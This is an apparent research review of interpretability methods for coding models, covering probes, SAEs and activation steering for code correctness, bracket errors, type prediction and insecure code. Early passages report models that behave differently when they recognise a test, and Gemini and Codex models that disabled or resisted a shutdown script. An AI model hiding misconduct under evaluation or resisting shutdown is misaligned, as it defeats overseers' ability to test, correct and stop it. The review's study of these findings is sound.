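The second position is to accept these results and change the goal. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set it out in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped aiming for a nearly complete account of how networks work, and now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI systems. It measures its progress on proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that stand in for those problems. The team says the approach would also suit people with other goals. Improving a coding model is an easy case because pass@1 or a count of vulnerabilities can serve as the test.

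Nanda's favourite example comes from safety testing. Anthropic's tests found no misconduct in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers took the difference between its activations on a prompt that described a test and one that described real use, then subtracted that difference from its activations as it ran. Misconduct reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The subtracted direction might have contained something that encourages misconduct, which DeepMind's team doubts but says researchers have to check. Despite years of work on SAEs, they did no better than this single pair of prompts.

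The researchers understood very little of what was happening inside Sonnet, and DeepMind classes the result as a use of internals, not as interpretability. It would hardly count as understanding under Sharkey and colleagues' definition either. That doesn't bother the pragmatists, who think a network has some legible structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. They are content to use the legible structure without explaining the rules of thumb.

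The team is equally willing to ignore internals altogether. It investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems in a terminal, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. Tools for looking inside such a large model were expensive, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model appeared to be confused by two conflicting instructions. Once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that kind of instruction.

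Cases like these led the team to a rule it calls method minimalism, which says that researchers should start with prompting, steering, probes and the model's own written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only once those have failed. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the essay appeared, Nanda says that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when researchers already know which concept they want. For a coding model, that would make an SAE a reasonable way to look for the cause of an unexplained fault, but a poor first choice for detecting a familiar one.

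### Concrete and tested

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by whether it is actionable, meaning that its findings about a model help people pursue a goal outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the finding. This condition is hard to meet, because someone might well have found the same fix by trial and error.

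Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how exactly the research specifies an action, and validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. Suppose a study finds that one attention head is active whenever a model writes an insecure query. If the researchers say only that this could inform work on secure code, the study scores low on both. If they propose halving that head's output and give the setting to use, the proposal is concrete but untested. It becomes validated when they show that the change reduces vulnerabilities. Under the paper's checklist, the method should also beat standard baselines such as prompting and fine-tuning, work across different settings and random seeds, and leave the model's other abilities intact.

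Much of the field falls short, and Orgad and colleagues blame incentives as well as methods. Researchers can publish a new technique without showing any use for it, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who complained that the work was not actionable enough. Many studies examine a single next-token prediction in a small model, whereas people use models to write long answers.

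Orgad and colleagues still support research with no immediate use. In 2021, Geva and colleagues described feed-forward layers as a kind of memory, in which patterns in the activations retrieve stored information. They proposed no particular action, but their description later guided methods for editing a model's weights. A strict demand for practical results at the time might have stopped that line of work.

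### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

In the 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh distinguishes learning something real about a model from improving a chosen metric, since research can do either without the other. Pragmatists say they track both, but he expects the metric to take over because it is easier to read. Using internals also takes extra work, and the results are then compared with those of simpler methods that avoid it. He therefore expects the pragmatic approach to favor projects that beat the baseline, regardless of what they teach researchers.

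His example is a method that Anthropic published in May 2026, which trains a language model to translate activations into ordinary text. Anthropic admits that nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given explanation, and that the translation may describe things the activation doesn't contain. Such a tool may be convenient, but Yogesh argues that it doesn't provide understanding and may not work for monitoring either. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* complains more broadly that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work, least of all within ten years.

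DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding if researchers use it to check a prediction derived from their explanation. In one project the team supervised, researchers studied what a model gains from training to reason at length. They hypothesized that a model without this training can already backtrack from a mistake but doesn't do so at the right times. So they had that model write the text and used the trained one only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. The experiment didn't have to beat a rival method, because it was meant to test an explanation. The team insists on strict comparison with baselines only when researchers claim to have found a better method.

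That distinction answers much of Yogesh's objection, but not all of it. The team also says that most useful contributions to safety are currently about methods, so the stricter standard will apply to much of the work. It recommends that researchers pause to look for a testable result after about two weeks of open exploration, which is a short time for basic science. Its members disagree about how much undirected research the field needs, but they accept that some researchers should do it. They also accept that a metric can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only detects when a model writes "I should lie now" would do well on a bad benchmark and miss real deception. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work, finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research.

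The dispute matters less to someone who wants a better coding model. They have already chosen a metric, and the value of an explanation depends on whether it leads to an improvement that simpler methods would have missed.

### The questions in dispute

The first disagreement is over whether a coding model computes something that tracks whether its program is correct or where a fault comes from. It may contain only loose correlates, such as the length of the problem. A probe can provide evidence if researchers test it on unfamiliar problems and compare its predictions with guesses based on the visible text.

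It is also unclear whether acting on such knowledge helps. In DeepMind's experiment, a direction in the model's activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, but we can't tell from that how the model would behave if someone shifted its activations along that direction. An intervention on a coding model helps only if it fixes more programs than it breaks.

An intervention that helps must also beat a baseline with the same resources. Suppose a probe picks the most promising of ten programs and raises the share of solved problems from 40% to 45%. If running tests on the same ten programs would reach 60%, the probe adds nothing. Where no tests exist, it may be the best option. A fair comparison gives both methods the same labelled examples, computation and tuning effort, and counts any SAE training towards those totals.

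Finally, people disagree about whether results from small models will hold at scale. The SAE experiments by Smith and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues used models with at most about 9 billion weights. The Sonnet result shows that a very simple intervention can work on a leading model, but only its developer had the access needed to try it. Ordinary training may also remove a fault from the next model before anyone has explained it, although Orgad and colleagues think some problems, such as hallucination, persist or get worse as models grow. Coding agents write long chains of reasoning and call tools over many steps, and DeepMind's team says most existing techniques work poorly on both.

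## Whether a coding model registers that its code is wrong

Gemma-2-2b, a small general-purpose model from Google, fails about 70% of the problems in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks. Tahimic and Cheng used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for signs of these failures in its activations. They searched separately for features that predict failure and features that prevent it, so their results show how large the gap can be between detecting an error and repairing it.

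### Four features out of 400,000

Each prompt contained a problem description, three test cases and the line "# Solution:", which got the model to start writing code. The model wrote one program per problem using greedy decoding, and a program counted as correct if it passed those same three tests. Tahimic and Cheng used half of the problems to choose features, a tenth to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for testing.

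They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt in each of the model's 26 layers and split it into features. To find predictors of failure, they compared how strongly each feature responded before wrong and before correct programs, using the t-statistic

t = (m_w − m_c) / √(s_w²/n_w + s_c²/n_c).

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero activations, n is the number of programs, and w and c stand for wrong and correct. t is large when the difference between the two means is large compared with the spread. Swapping w and c gives features that predict correct code.

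For steering, they wanted features that behave like switches, so they ignored how strongly a feature activated and computed a separation score, which is the share of correct programs before which the feature was active minus the same share for wrong programs. The best feature scored 0.221, which is far from switch-like behavior. A feature active before 50% of correct programs and 28% of wrong ones would score about the same.

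The search started with over 400,000 features and excluded those that were often active on ordinary text. The best of so many candidates will look good partly by luck, so the results on the held-out problems matter most.

### An alarm that almost always sounds

On those problems, the feature that best predicted failure had a precision P of 0.703, meaning that 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong. Its recall R was 0.985, meaning that it flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs. The usual summary of the two is

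F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which comes to 0.821. The best predictor of success had an F1 of only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model represents wrong code as a detectable anomaly but has no matching representation of correct code, and they suggest using the first feature as an alarm for reviewers.

The base rate of wrong programs explains most of this result. The published percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, of which 272 were wrong. On those numbers, the error detector would have flagged 381 programs, including 113 of the 116 correct ones. Flagging every program without looking inside the model would have given an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than the detector. The supposedly poor predictor of correct code did better than calling every program correct, which would have given an F1 of 0.460.

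AUROC, the ranking score that Smith and colleagues used for their probes, is a fairer measure because it doesn't depend on how many programs are wrong. Both predictors scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model's activations before it answers contain some information about whether it will fail, but these two features capture little of it, about equally in each direction.

The same problem affects the finding that the alarm improves at higher sampling temperatures, with F1 rising from 0.821 to 0.986. Higher temperatures presumably produce more wrong programs, which raises the F1 of any alarm that flags nearly everything.

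### Eleven repairs and seventeen breakages

Tahimic and Cheng steered the model by adding the direction of their best "correct" feature to the residual stream at layer 16. In one example, the original program was supposed to count the characters in a string but returned zero for each of them. The program written with steering counted them correctly. Overall, steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, which would be 11 and 17 programs in a test set of that size.

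Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs and 300 are correct. Steering all of them fixes about 28 of the 700 incorrect programs (4.04%) and breaks about 44 of the 300 correct ones (14.66%). The number of correct programs falls from 300 to 284.

Tahimic and Cheng therefore suggest steering only when a predictor expects an error. If a share p of the flagged programs is wrong, and the two rates are the same among flagged programs as among all programs, steering breaks even when

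0.0404 p = 0.1466 (1 − p),

so p = 0.1466 / 0.187 ≈ 0.78. More than about 78% of the flagged programs must be wrong before steering helps, and the alarm reaches only 70.3%. Combining the two would still break more programs than it repaired. Even a perfect detector would gain only the 28 repairs, raising pass@1 from 30% to just under 33%.

A different steering strength might do better, because the researchers chose the strength that repaired the most programs in their calibration set and did not count the programs it broke. The rates might also differ among flagged programs, since a correct program that the model nearly got wrong could be easier to break.

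The steering feature may also have little to do with correctness. When Tahimic and Cheng edited the weights so that the model could no longer write the feature's direction into the residual stream, 83.6% of the correct programs broke, compared with 19.0% when they removed an unrelated feature. They conclude that the direction is necessary for generating code. But the edited model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and the tokens that the feature promotes most are spaces, tabs and comment markers. The model may therefore need the feature to write any code, whether or not the code is correct.

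Removing the unrelated feature also repaired 5.5% of the wrong programs, compared with 4.04% for steering. The comparison is rough because removing a feature edits the model's weights and steering does not, but it suggests that some wrong programs become correct under almost any disturbance to the model.

Tahimic and Cheng also measured which parts of the prompt the model attended to. Steering towards "correct" raised the share of attention on the test cases by 14.60 percentage points, and steering towards "incorrect" lowered it by 12.69 points. The second figure is hard to interpret, because the "incorrect" feature needed a steering strength of 287, ten times that of the "correct" feature, and made the model repeat the digit 8. Tahimic and Cheng recommend that prompts give concrete tests priority over long descriptions. This may still be good advice, and developers could check it without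 interpretability by changing the prompts and measuring pass@1, which Tahimic and Cheng did not do.

### Stronger claims for a single direction

*Interpreting Code Correctness in Language Models through Activation Steering*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports much better results. The researchers studied two coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and its 7B version. They extracted a single correctness direction by contrasting activations, then added it to the residual stream or subtracted it. On MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests, adding the direction raised pass@1 by up to 15.6% in the smaller model and 11.0% in the larger one. Subtracting it lowered pass@1 by up to 12.9% in the smaller model and 11.7% in the larger one.

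A change in pass@1 already subtracts the programs that steering breaks, so these gains would mean that the direction repairs far more programs than it breaks. Several differences could explain the gap. Tahimic and Cheng steered with one SAE feature, chosen for how often it was active, while a direction taken straight from the activations can combine many weak signals and avoids the SAE's reconstruction error. The Qwen models specialise in code and are trained to follow instructions, so they may be able to solve more of the problems they fail. The gains are also maxima ("as much as"), and the best result from many layers and steering strengths will overstate the benefit unless the researchers chose the layer and strength on other problems.

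The losses from subtracting the direction are weaker evidence than they look, because steering can lower a model's pass rate even when it pushes towards correct code. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, ran a similar experiment on DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that starts with a masked answer and fills in its tokens over several steps. They computed a steering direction by subtracting the average activation of failing attempts from that of passing ones. DiffuCoder's pass@1 was 0.433 without steering and averaged 0.429 with ten random directions of the same size. Steering towards "failing" lowered it to 0.298, but steering towards "passing" also lowered it, to 0.388. In a follow-up on 30 tasks, the model solved 15 without steering. With steering towards "passing", it solved 14 when all positions were steered and 15 when only the positions that were still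 masked were steered.

Miglani and colleagues suggest that a general verdict is too coarse to repair a program. A program that needs a different boundary condition and one that needs a new algorithm both fail the tests, so they contribute to the same average. Later layers may also compensate for the change. DiffuCoder works differently from the Qwen models, so its results don't refute the workshop paper. A replication would show whether the gain is real if it reported repairs and breakages separately, on problems not used to choose the setting.

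*CASS-RTL* (2026) describes steering a model that writes hardware design code with several directions instead of one, using a subspace computed from attention heads that are sensitive to correctness. The subspace could represent different kinds of error, although the method still applies one general notion of "correct" to every program.

### Evidence from CorrSteer, mostly outside coding

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) selects the SAE features whose activity while the model writes its answer correlates most with success. Tahimic and Cheng selected features using only the last token of the prompt. CorrSteer then steers the model by adding the selected features at their average strength on correct answers. None of its eight benchmarks involves writing code, so it applies to coding only by analogy.

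On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, steering with one chosen feature per layer raised the accuracy of Gemma-2 2B from 52.2% to 55.5%. Fine-tuning raised it to 55.8% but changed more answers, correcting 1,616 and spoiling 1,108, while steering corrected 697 and spoiled 182. Cho and colleagues calculate a side-effect ratio by dividing the number of spoiled answers by the total number spoiled or corrected. The ratio is 0.21 for steering and 0.41 for fine-tuning, and a ratio above 0.5 means that more answers were spoiled than corrected. Tahimic and Cheng's 17 spoiled and 11 corrected answers give a ratio of 0.61.

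Steering did badly on GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths problems and the benchmark most like programming. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to an average of 40.3%, and results varied widely between runs. Two variants that used fewer features lost about one percentage point. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy, to 47.0%. Cho and colleagues attribute steering's poor result to adding the same vector at every step, when different steps of a solution may need different help. The same problem applies to writing a program, since the vector that helps a model set up a loop may not help it handle an empty list.

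### A hard problem or a wrong program

Detection does better when researchers train an ordinary probe on the full activation. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained one on Qwen3-4B's activations for 444 competitive-programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. Using only the activation at the last prompt token, the probe predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length, which the probe could have used as a shortcut, scored 0.657 by itself. The probe still scored 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the part of each activation entry that prompt length could predict linearly.

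But this probe can't have detected a bug, because the model hadn't written any code yet. It may be measuring how difficult the problem is for this model. Tahimic and Cheng's features have the same limitation, since they also come from the end of the prompt.

Researchers need several attempts at the same problem to tell whether a probe detects wrong code or only hard problems. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) sampled ten attempts per problem from each of two larger models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe that read the activation at the end of the finished code had an AUROC of 0.895 over all programs, and a probe given only the problem scored 0.891. Nearly all of the first probe's high score came from recognising hard problems. When the researchers compared only correct and wrong programs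 for the same problem, its score fell to 0.620 and the second probe's fell to 0.514.

For gpt-oss, by contrast, the probe scored 0.781 within a problem on the finished code, so that model's activations contain information about the particular program. But the within-problem score dropped to 0.623 when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another.

Miglani and colleagues found further evidence that some of the signal concerns the code itself. They made small, controlled changes to programs, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and tested whether DiffuCoder's activations distinguished the versions that passed from those that failed. The activations did so with an AUROC of 0.670 on MBPP+ and 0.692 on HumanEval+, which differences in general style can't easily explain.

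### Choosing among several attempts

A signal that separates correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem could help a developer choose the best of several programs without running them. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. A wrong solution begins its loop with `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which steps through the odd positions. CodeLlama 7B, an open coding model, gave this version a higher probability than the correct one, and asking the model how confident it was didn't rank them correctly either. A direction computed from pairs of correct and incorrect programs ranked the correct version higher.

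Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues used such directions to choose among samples from four models, and improved on pass@1 by an average of 21.3% on HumanEval. RankEF, a separate model trained to rank code, improved on it by 17.7%. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks are more practical and call software libraries, the directions improved on pass@1 by 51.1%, but choosing a program at random also improved on it by 32.5%, so the gain over random choice was about 14%. A random choice from the same samples should match pass@1, so the baseline programs were probably generated differently.

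The method's accuracy also depends on the data. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, note that in earlier work the method's best accuracy at picking the correct program out of four was between 41% and 63%, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. They tried 576 combinations of model, data, prompt wording and ways of extracting the direction, and found no single best configuration. They also built pairs of programs that differed only in the fault, to try to get a cleaner direction. On BigCodeBench, this direction separated the artificial pairs very accurately but did not generalize to programs that models had written.

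### Token probabilities and asking the model

A probe needs labelled examples and access to the activations, so it should do better than asking the model. Campos and colleagues showed each model its own program, asked whether the program was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. They compared this score with a probe on the activations from the same question and a probe on a small part of those activations that appeared to cause the answer. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the program was correct, averaged over Python, C++ and Java.

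| Score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe on the full activation | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Probe on the causal part | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

The probes have a clear advantage when the language stays the same. When it changes, they lose most of that advantage for Qwen3-Coder and all of it for gpt-oss. Within a single problem, every method then scored between 0.58 and 0.64, and the probability of "Yes" scored highest for Qwen3-Coder.

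Miglani and colleagues also found little advantage in reading activations when they compared attempts at the same problem. For a Qwen2.5-Coder model, the probe scored 0.677, while the probability the model assigned to its own program scored 0.703. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token scored 0.838. That comparison covered only 19 problems, and the researchers chose the probe's layer using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe.

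Letting a model reason before it answers helps a little but takes more compute. On a sample of 498 programs, gpt-oss wrote about 1,100 tokens of reasoning per program, and the AUROC of its "Yes" probability rose from 0.68 to 0.73. Campos and colleagues measured agreement among several attempts by how similar the attempts' activations were. This measure did little better than chance at predicting which LiveCodeBench problems Qwen3-Coder would solve.

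The most direct evidence on whether understanding a mechanism helps comes from Campos and colleagues, who searched for six dimensions of the activation that controlled the model's yes-or-no verdict. Copying the values of these dimensions from one program's run into another's should transfer the verdict too. A probe on the six dimensions predicted whether Qwen3-Coder's verdict was right in a new language better than any ordinary method, by 0.042 on average. Random sets of six dimensions did much worse, so the small number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the gain.

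The advantage did not extend to gpt-oss, to other benchmarks or to predicting whether the program was correct. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six dimensions produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a probe on them predicted whether the verdict was right no better than a probe on random dimensions did.

### When tests can be run

None of these studies could show that a probe judges correctness more accurately than the tests, because the researchers used the tests to decide which programs were correct. If a developer has a good test suite that runs quickly, running it makes more sense than using a probe. The suite also makes steering less attractive, since the developer can show the model the error message and ask it to try again. In Di Cicco's study, the first retry repaired 14 of 266 failed programs, or 5.3%. That is similar to the rate for steering in Tahimic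 and Cheng's study, though the model and problems were different, and retrying doesn't require access to the activations.

The case for using a probe is stronger before any code exists. The probe could identify problems that a small model will probably fail, and sending those straight to a larger model would avoid a failed attempt. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the probe only recognises hard problems. But it would have to beat other ways of estimating difficulty, such as a classifier run on the problem statement. Di Cicco compared his probe only with prompt length.

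Developers may also lack adequate tests, or need a working copy of the whole system to run them. Campos and colleagues recommend using correctness predictors to decide which problems need closer checking, not which attempt to keep. A probe could also point to the faulty line, which a failed test doesn't do. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes probes designed to do this by reading the activations at every token of the code.

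The most useful experiment would start with programs that have passed the available tests. Some will still be wrong, and benchmarks with extended test suites, such as HumanEval+, can identify which. Researchers could train a probe on one benchmark and use it on another to choose which of these programs a person should review. They would compare the probe with token probabilities, with asking the model whether its code is correct, and with using the same amount of computation to write more tests. If the probe found more hidden faults than these alternatives for the same number of reviews, including among attempts at the same problem, it would be useful even where tests exist. If it mainly picked out hard problems, developers could use it to decide where to test more, but it would be little help in judging whether a particular program works.

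## Tracing particular coding faults to a mechanism

Programs fail for many reasons, and a developer can't tell which one applies from a direction for "wrong" in general. A missing bracket or an unsafe function call is a more specific target. Researchers can collect examples of one such fault, find the components that behave differently when it occurs, and change those components while the model writes. They have tried this, or something close to it, on unbalanced brackets, incorrect types, insecure code and programs that don't meet part of the request.

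### Too few closing brackets

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could close the brackets in short pieces of Python such as `print(str(str(245`, which needs three closing brackets. The models' tokenizers have a single token for each run of one to four closing brackets, so a model chooses how many to write in one step. All seven models were almost perfect when one or two brackets were missing. When four were missing, the four versions of GPT-2 scored 0%, Llama 2 7B scored 1%, Pythia 6.9B scored 83% and CodeLlama 7B scored 87%.

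To find the cause, the researchers used a technique called the logit lens to see what each attention head and neuron would predict by itself. They multiplied the vector that each component adds to the residual stream by the matrix that produces the model's token scores. A head counted as right if it scored the correct run of brackets at least as high as the other three. Rai and colleagues regarded a head as part of a "sound" mechanism if it was right at least 70% of the time for more than one of the four lengths, and called less reliable ones "faulty".

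Only 34 of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads reached 70% accuracy for any length, and 27 of those did so for just one. But one head in layer 30 was right almost every time for all four lengths, better than the whole model's average of 96%. So when the model made a mistake, this head had often raised the score of the right answer, but other components had raised the score of a wrong one by more. Suppose four brackets is correct. The reliable head adds 2 to the score for four brackets and 1 to the score for three, while the rest of the network adds 3 to the score for four and 4.5 to the score for three. The totals are 5 and 5.5, so the model writes three brackets. Doubling the head's output makes the totals 7 and 6.5, so the model writes four.

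Most of the other components promote several answers at once. One neuron in CodeLlama's layer 19 raises the scores for both three and four brackets when its activation is positive, and for a single bracket when its activation is negative. The neuron therefore helps the model distinguish one bracket from four, but not three from four.

The researchers' method, RASteer, ranks components by how many lengths of bracket run they handle well. It breaks ties by F1, which here measures whether a component promotes a run when, and only when, that run is correct. It then multiplies the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2 at every token. Amplifying ten heads took GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. Amplifying sixty brought every model close to 100% on every length, except that GPT-2 Small still failed on four. Amplifying neurons alone did little,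 particularly in the smaller models.

A correction like this could easily damage other code, so Rai and colleagues also ran three of the models on HumanEval with 20 heads amplified. CodeLlama fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, a loss of one problem out of 164. Pythia solved one more problem and Llama 2 solved nine more, rising from 11.58% to 17.07%. We can't tell from the scores whether Llama 2's gain came from better bracket matching. With 60 heads amplified, CodeLlama and Pythia lost between 1 and 1.5%.

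The baseline was another interpretability method, which used patching to find heads that matter at any stage of the task, including early ones that only pass information to later layers. Amplifying those heads worked about as well as RASteer in models with over a billion weights but failed in smaller ones. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five such early heads to RASteer's ten cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. Amplifying a head can hurt accuracy even when the task requires that head, presumably because later layers depend on its output having the usual strength.

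The diagnosis is incomplete. GPT-2 Medium responded to steering even though it has no more heads that are accurate on four brackets than GPT-2 Small, and Rai and colleagues could not explain the difference. The test prompts also used the same templates as the training prompts with different numbers, and the researchers acknowledge that such synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. Developers can fix the fault more easily with ordinary software, which can count open brackets exactly and block a token that would leave them unbalanced. The experiment is more useful as evidence that a model can compute the right answer and then fail to use it.

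### Types that change when the names do

Python and TypeScript let programmers choose whether to declare a variable's type, such as text or a whole number. Companies with millions of lines of untyped code would like a model to add the missing declarations. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) found that edits with no effect on what a program does can make a model predict the wrong type. In one Python file, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` changed the model's answer from the correct type, `dict`, to `Repository`, a type it had made up.

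The researchers tested the 1-billion and 7-billion-weight versions of StarCoderBase, an open coding model, on examples built from real code on GitHub. They started with a type that the model predicted correctly, then renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other type declarations until the prediction was wrong. They took the average activation before the edits, at the last token before the answer, subtracted the average after the edits, and added the difference back at five neighbouring layers.

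The results depended heavily on the kind of edit. In held-out Python programs with renamed types, steering the smaller model recovered 90% of the lost predictions, compared with 10% for a random vector. For deleted declarations, steering recovered 48% and a random vector 20%. For renamed variables, the figures were 24% and 17%, so almost any disturbance would have produced most of that small recovery. Steering the larger model recovered 84%, 49% and 20% for the same three edits. A vector computed from TypeScript recovered 85% of the Python predictions lost to renamed types, so it can't simply encode the name of a Python type.

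Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the edits stop the model from recognising that it should predict a type, and that the vector restores this. But the edited programs contain artificial names such as `Type0`, so the vector may partly work by removing the effect of unusual names. Either explanation would account for the recovery, but they differ on whether the vector should help with a program that has ordinary names and that the model still gets wrong.

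Fine-tuning for a single pass over the renamed-type examples matched steering's accuracy on the kind of edit where steering did best, although steering needs no change to the weights. The model had got every test program wrong before steering, so the recovery figures don't measure how many correct predictions the same vector would break. A developer could also run the type checker, which catches many bad guesses, and ask the model to try again.

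In *Understanding LLM Behavior on HPC Data via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rahman, Guha and Menon later applied a similar method to data races, which are bugs where the result depends on which thread reaches a piece of memory first. They asked Llama-3 8B which of 262 snippets of parallel code contained a data race, and it got 149 right. Adding a vector averaged from prompts that contained eight worked examples raised this to 172, while adding random noise lowered it to 139. Putting the eight examples in the prompt raised it to 212, so the vector gave a little over a third of the improvement that ordinary prompting did.

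### Insecure code

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) compared steering against prompting and fine-tuning, and measured whether the steered code still worked. They sampled Python programs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labelled each safe or vulnerable with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for known dangerous patterns without running it. This gave 9,342 pairs of safe and vulnerable programs, covering five kinds of vulnerability. In one pair, the vulnerable program passes text from a web request to `eval`, which would run any code an attacker sent, while the safe program splits the text at its commas.

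Probes on the pairs showed where the model's activations distinguish safe from vulnerable code. To find out which heads affect what the model writes, Yan and Yao set one head's output to zero and fed the model both finished programs. For each program they recorded the average log-probability per token, which is higher when the model finds the text more likely. The head's effect is

effect = (S′ − V′) − (S − V),

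where S and V are the values for the safe and vulnerable programs, and S′ and V′ are the same values with the head switched off. If S and V are −0.50 and −0.55, the model prefers the safe program by 0.05. If switching off the head changes them to −0.54 and −0.56, the preference shrinks to 0.02. The effect is −0.03, so the head was helping the safe program.

This test covered the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. Within that group, a head's probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its effect, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.02. The most influential head for each vulnerability ranked between 64th and 249th by probe accuracy. The other 768 heads were not switched off, so they might matter too.

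For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run scripts in another user's browser, steering the heads with the largest effects cut the share of vulnerable programs from 54.9% to 17.6%, while steering heads chosen by probe accuracy cut it only to 52.9%. The choice of heads mattered much less for unsafe deserialization, in which a program loads stored data that can carry an attacker's commands. There, the share was 19.6% with the largest-effect heads and 23.5% with the heads chosen by probe accuracy.

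But steering towards safety alone often made the programs less likely to be correct. So Yan and Yao computed a second direction from pairs of safe programs in which only one was correct. Their method, DuoSteer, adds the safety direction at the heads that most affect safety and the correctness direction at the heads that most affect correctness. The table compares it with prompts that list security pitfalls to avoid and with fine-tuning on safe, correct programs. Each cell gives the percentage of vulnerable programs, then the percentage of correct ones.

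| Vulnerability | Unsteered | DuoSteer | Prompt with hints | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 30.0 / 61.4 | 21.4 / 51.4 | 25.7 / 52.9 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 3.9 / 82.3 | 15.7 / 86.3 | 70.6 / 72.5 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 37.2 / 27.5 | 25.5 / 13.7 | 47.1 / 2.0 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 | 9.8 / 33.3 | 19.6 / 51.0 |
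| Unsafe deserialization | 64.7 / 58.8 | 0.0 / 94.1 | 11.8 / 15.7 | 23.5 / 45.1 |

Averaged over the five rows, DuoSteer lowers the vulnerability rate by 26.1 percentage points (26.9 in the abstract) and raises correctness by 7.5 points. Cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization account for nearly nine-tenths of the drop in vulnerabilities. For path traversal, where an attacker supplies a file name that reaches outside the intended folder, steering barely reduces vulnerabilities and breaks more programs.

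GPT-4.1 judged correctness in the table. Unit tests were available for three of the vulnerabilities, and their results changed in the same directions as GPT-4.1's judgments. Under DuoSteer, the share of tasks passing every test rose from 62.7% to 88.2% for deserialization and from 43.1% to 51.0% for code injection, but fell from 86.3% to 78.4% for cross-site scripting.

The researchers chose the settings in the table using the same tasks they report results on, so they also tested settings chosen on other data. They score both goals together by multiplying the correctness rate by the share of programs that are not vulnerable. This score can differ from the share of programs that are both safe and correct, because the safe programs may be the ones that don't work. With the settings chosen on other data, the score still rose by 35.2 points for cross-site scripting and 73.3 for deserialization,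 but by only 0.9 for code injection. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of using greedy decoding reduced the gain for deserialization from 73.3 points to 29.9.

On Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, DuoSteer cut cross-site scripting from 27.5% to 2.0% and unsafe deserialization from 35.3% to 11.8%. The combined score rose for all five vulnerabilities, but only the gain for cross-site scripting was clearly larger than chance would explain.

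These results are the strongest evidence so far that a serious coding fault can be corrected through a model's internals. However, the comparison with fine-tuning is uneven. DuoSteer used separate directions, heads and strengths for each vulnerability, while a single fine-tuned model had to cover all five after one pass through 5,000 programs. In real use, DuoSteer would also need a way to identify which vulnerability a request invites before the model starts writing. The evaluation measured correctness only on the security tasks, so the effect of the same steering on unrelated code, such as a sorting function, is unknown.

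### Losing track of the prompt

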